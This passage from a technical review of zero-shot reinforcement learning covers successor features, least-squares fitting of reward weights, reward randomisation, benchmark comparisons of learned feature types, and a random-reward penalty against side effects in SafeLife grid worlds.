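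Predicting the long term also makes it easier to decide which features to keep. Suppose an agent moves at random on a ring of 100 positions, and two features are waves around the ring, one with one peak and the other with five. After one step, the first wave keeps 99.8% of its height on average and the second keeps 95.1%, so the two look almost equally important. When these fractions are added up over all future steps with γ = 0.99, the totals are 84 and 17. This larger gap makes it easier to identify the one-peak wave as more important when a network has room for only a few features. Touati and colleagues suggest that this is why features based on long-term visits did better in their tests than features based on single transitions.

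### Turning a new reward into weights

Zero-shot agents need weights for each new reward, and designers usually find them by least squares. The designer collects states with known rewards (Touati and colleagues used 10,000 for most tasks) and chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error:

w_r = argmin E[(r(s) − φ(s) · w)²] = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr].

If the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, fitting the weights recovers the right values regardless of which states the designer collected. Otherwise, the fit discards part of the reward, and the consequences range from none to total failure.

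Take a ring of 12 positions where the agent can move either way or stay put, with the sine and cosine as features and equal data from every position. Three rewards lead to very different results:

| True reward | Fitted reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at position 3 | A wave that peaks at position 3 with height 0.17 | Goes to position 3, which is optimal |
| 1 at positions 0 and 6 | Zero everywhere | Has no reason to prefer any position |
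| 1 at position 0, and 0.4 at positions 5, 6 and 7 | A very low wave that peaks at position 6 | Goes to position 6 and earns 0.4 per step instead of 1 |

In the first row, the fit captures only a sixth of the squared reward, yet the policy is perfect, so the size of the error is a poor predictor of how much value the policy loses. Di Ventura and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the fitted reward, plus a term for errors in the successor features. For the first row at γ = 0.99, the bound is 167 points, although no policy could lose more than 100.

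Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out when least squares is the right choice. An agent that knows only the fitted weights should follow the policy that is best for the average of all rewards with those weights. If the reward in each state is independent random noise, that average is exactly φ · w, so acting on the fitted reward is optimal on average, but it may not be for other kinds of reward. In the maze with features x and y, each single goal gives different fitted weights, so the weights identify the goal. The agent fails only because it maximizes the linear reward defined by those weights, which leads it to a corner.

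Even a good fit can select a poor policy, because the policies themselves are imperfect. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which the weights computed for a forward-backward model were systematically worse than others the same model could have used. Its method starts from the computed weights and adjusts them to increase the return estimated from recorded data, without retraining the model. The paper reports better results on simulated robots and long-distance navigation.

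Reward randomisation draws the weights at random instead of fitting them. On the ring, a weight vector with a random direction sends the agent to each of the 12 positions with equal probability, so 35 draws have a 95% chance of including any given position. In the third row, where least squares fails, a designer who runs the resulting policies and scores them on the true reward would find position 0. The true reward lies outside the span of the features, so the designer has to compute the scores from test episodes or recorded visits rather than a dot product.

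Ollivier's analysis implies that the weights should be drawn from a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of E[φφᵀ], the matrix in the least-squares formula. If a feature doubles in size, its typical weight then halves and the distribution of rewards stays the same, so the search no longer depends on whether a feature is measured in metres or centimetres. Many feature-learning methods achieve roughly the same thing by training the features to be uncorrelated and equally large.

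### Comparisons between features

Touati and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, with 13 tasks in a maze and on three simulated robots. They tested forward-backward representations and ten other sources of features, mostly with 50 features and three datasets. For each task they also trained an ordinary agent on the same data with the true reward. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of that agent's score on average, and Laplacian features reached 74%. The other methods did well in some environments and badly in others.

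Bagatella and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 65 tasks. The robot scores below are out of 1,000, and the goal scores are percentages of successful attempts. The goal tasks include mazes and moving objects with a robot arm. The predictor in the fourth row looks several steps ahead, but only under the behaviour recorded in the data:

| Features | Robots, from joint readings | Robots, from images | Goals, from state readings | Goals, from images |
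|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 15% | 31% |
| Hilbert representations | 620 | 391 | 38% | 33% |
| Forward-backward | 648 | 456 | 39% | 40% |
| Latent prediction, recorded behaviour | 645 | 582 | 30% | 42% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38% | 41% |

The choice of features changes the robot score by little more than a tenth when the agent receives joint readings, but with images the best method scores more than twice as high as the worst. Latent prediction scores highest with images, and predicting further ahead helps. A version that predicts only one step scored 514, one that predicts several steps of recorded behaviour scored 582, and TD-JEPA, which predicts the behaviour of its own policies, scored 629.

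No one kind of feature is best on every task. When moving a single cube using state readings, Hilbert representations succeeded 74% of the time and TD-JEPA 34%. In one maze, forward-backward representations succeeded 52% of the time and Hilbert representations 2%. Training details also affect performance. Bagatella and colleagues gave every method the same network design and tuned each one, which raised some older methods' scores with image inputs to 1.3 to 2.4 times the published figures.

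The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* found that forward-backward models overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. As the dataset became smaller or less varied, the predicted values rose while the actual returns stayed low. A designer who searches over weights with such a model should therefore rank the policies by their returns in test episodes rather than by the model's estimates, which may favour the worst ones.

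*Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the linear form to the dynamics. A second weight vector describes how the world responds to actions, such as how slippery the ground is, so one network can cover new rewards and new dynamics. In a grid world with unseen combinations of both, it reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. A version trained with varied rewards but fixed dynamics reached only 86.8%, so nearly all the gain came from varying the dynamics.

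All these tests use weights fitted to tasks that people chose, such as walking or reaching a place. They measure whether the space contains useful policies, but not how often randomly drawn weights would produce one.

### Untrained networks and random rewards

Touati and colleagues included an untrained network as a baseline, and it did surprisingly well on the four-legged robot, though not in the other environments. Random features can work because each output of an untrained network is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the state. Some of these functions peak in the middle of a room, which no weighted sum of x and y can do. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any reward. But random features aren't trained to capture what the agent can influence, so a random network may need many more outputs than a trained one.

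Chen and colleagues built a transfer method on random features in 2023. From recorded data without rewards, their model learns to predict the future totals of many random features after a given sequence of actions. When a new reward is given, the method fits it to the features by least squares. The model can then estimate the return of any action sequence, and the agent plans by comparing several. The agent doesn't need a stored policy for each weight vector, but unlike the zero-shot methods, it has to plan at every step.

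Random Latent Exploration, which Mahankali and colleagues proposed in 2024, is closer to reward randomisation. It adds random rewards, defined by random weights on a network's features, to the task's own reward. They report that it scored higher overall than other exploration methods on Atari games and simulated robots. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they keep the original reward throughout training, so the agent never has to switch back to it. However, the size of the random part matters, as it does whenever part of the reward is fixed.

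Functional reward encodings, which Frans and colleagues introduced in 2024, go beyond weighted sums. According to Di Ventura and colleagues, a network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short code, and a policy learns to act on that code. The training rewards include rewards for reaching goals, linear functions of the state and the outputs of random networks. Because the code doesn't have to be linear in the reward, the policy can learn to treat it as the location of a goal, which would solve the maze problem. But several rewards can share a code, and the policy is then a compromise between them. Ollivier notes that it is unclear how much the results depend on the choice of random networks.

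Turner and colleagues used a random reward for a different purpose in 2020, to stop an agent from causing damage that its reward doesn't mention. They worked in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent with a task such as building a pattern can easily wreck other patterns on the way. Turner and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the grid, took a random linear function of its code as an auxiliary reward, and learned the value Q_aux of each action under that reward. The agent's own reward then became

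R(s, a) − λ |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, do nothing)|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could still earn 20 auxiliary points if it did nothing, but only 12 after trampling a pattern. With λ = 0.1, trampling costs it 0.8 points. An action that raised the figure to 28 would cost the same, because the penalty applies to any change in what the agent could achieve.

The auxiliary reward doesn't have to represent anything people value. Actions that disrupt a large part of the grid tend to change how much reward the agent can obtain under many different reward functions, so even an arbitrary one can be used to detect them. With a single random reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. But the code has to record whatever the penalty is meant to protect. If two grids have the same code now and at every later step, the auxiliary reward can't penalise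 turning one into the other. Multiplying the auxiliary weights by ten also makes the penalty ten times larger unless λ is reduced by the same factor.

### Few features or many

Even when features are learned, a short list of them limits what a search can find, while one feature per state makes the space too large to search.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off in a four-room grid world with 104 cells. They divided the grid into square blocks and used one feature per block. Blocks of four by four cells give 9 features, blocks of two by two give 36, and single cells give 104. If a designer tried ten values per weight, the number of reward functions would rise from a billion with 9 features to 10^104 with single cells. But single cells would let the designer reward standing in one particular doorway, which the large blocks don't allow.

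As the number of features grew, the error from fitting rewards to the features fell to zero. But networks that had to handle all weight vectors at once learned their successor features less accurately. Forward-backward representations had no such fitting error, but they approximated future visits poorly with few features and better with more. The methods differed mostly in the source of their error, and their total error stayed similar.

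Well-chosen features improve the trade-off. On a 100-by-100 grid, a sine and a cosine in each direction give four features, which are enough to specify any of the 10,000 cells as a goal but can't express most rewards that involve several cells. A designer can also narrow the space by restricting what the features depend on. In 2021, Touati and Ollivier gave the forward network images but gave the backward network only the agent's position. The rewards could then be any function of position, linear or not, and the designer didn't have to list the positions of interest.

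Features that are optimal for zero-shot tests can be a bad choice for a search. Ollivier analyses the case of a single feature in a world where the agent can reach any state and stay there, with γ close to 1. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. With this feature, the agent goes to whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so random weights would produce only two behaviours. Ollivier suggests mixing different kinds of training reward to avoid such narrow features, but how well this works is unclear.

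### Whether people would recognise the behaviours

In Monster-Hunt, anyone can see that the weights [5, 0, 0] reward joint catches, but weights on learned features are rarely this easy to interpret. The rewards a search can reach depend only on the span of the features, so training does not push each output to have a meaning of its own. A designer can learn little from the weights alone and has to look at what the policies do.

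In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave random weight vectors to policies based on Hilbert representations for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot moved in varied and meaningful ways when the features came from joint readings, but its movements were limited and similar when the features came from images. The evidence is a visual comparison of trajectories on one robot, so it doesn't establish how many distinct behaviours a person would count.

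The features may not have caused the problem. On a standing task, the rewards predicted from images still rose with the true return, as did those predicted from joint readings. Long-term values predicted from images followed the return much less closely than those predicted from joint readings. The weights probably still defined different rewards, but the network couldn't learn the different policies needed to maximize them. When Sun and colleagues trained the image network separately to capture the robot's dynamics, the value estimates and the returns both improved.

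Even with accurate policies, the differences that the features record may not be the ones people notice. A robot's features might separate two gaits that differ only in the timing of one joint, which most people would call the same walk, but give a limp and a normal stride almost the same values. Hand-written features avoid this mismatch because a person has already decided which differences count. With learned features, someone has to decide after training, by watching the policies or counting events that the features don't measure.
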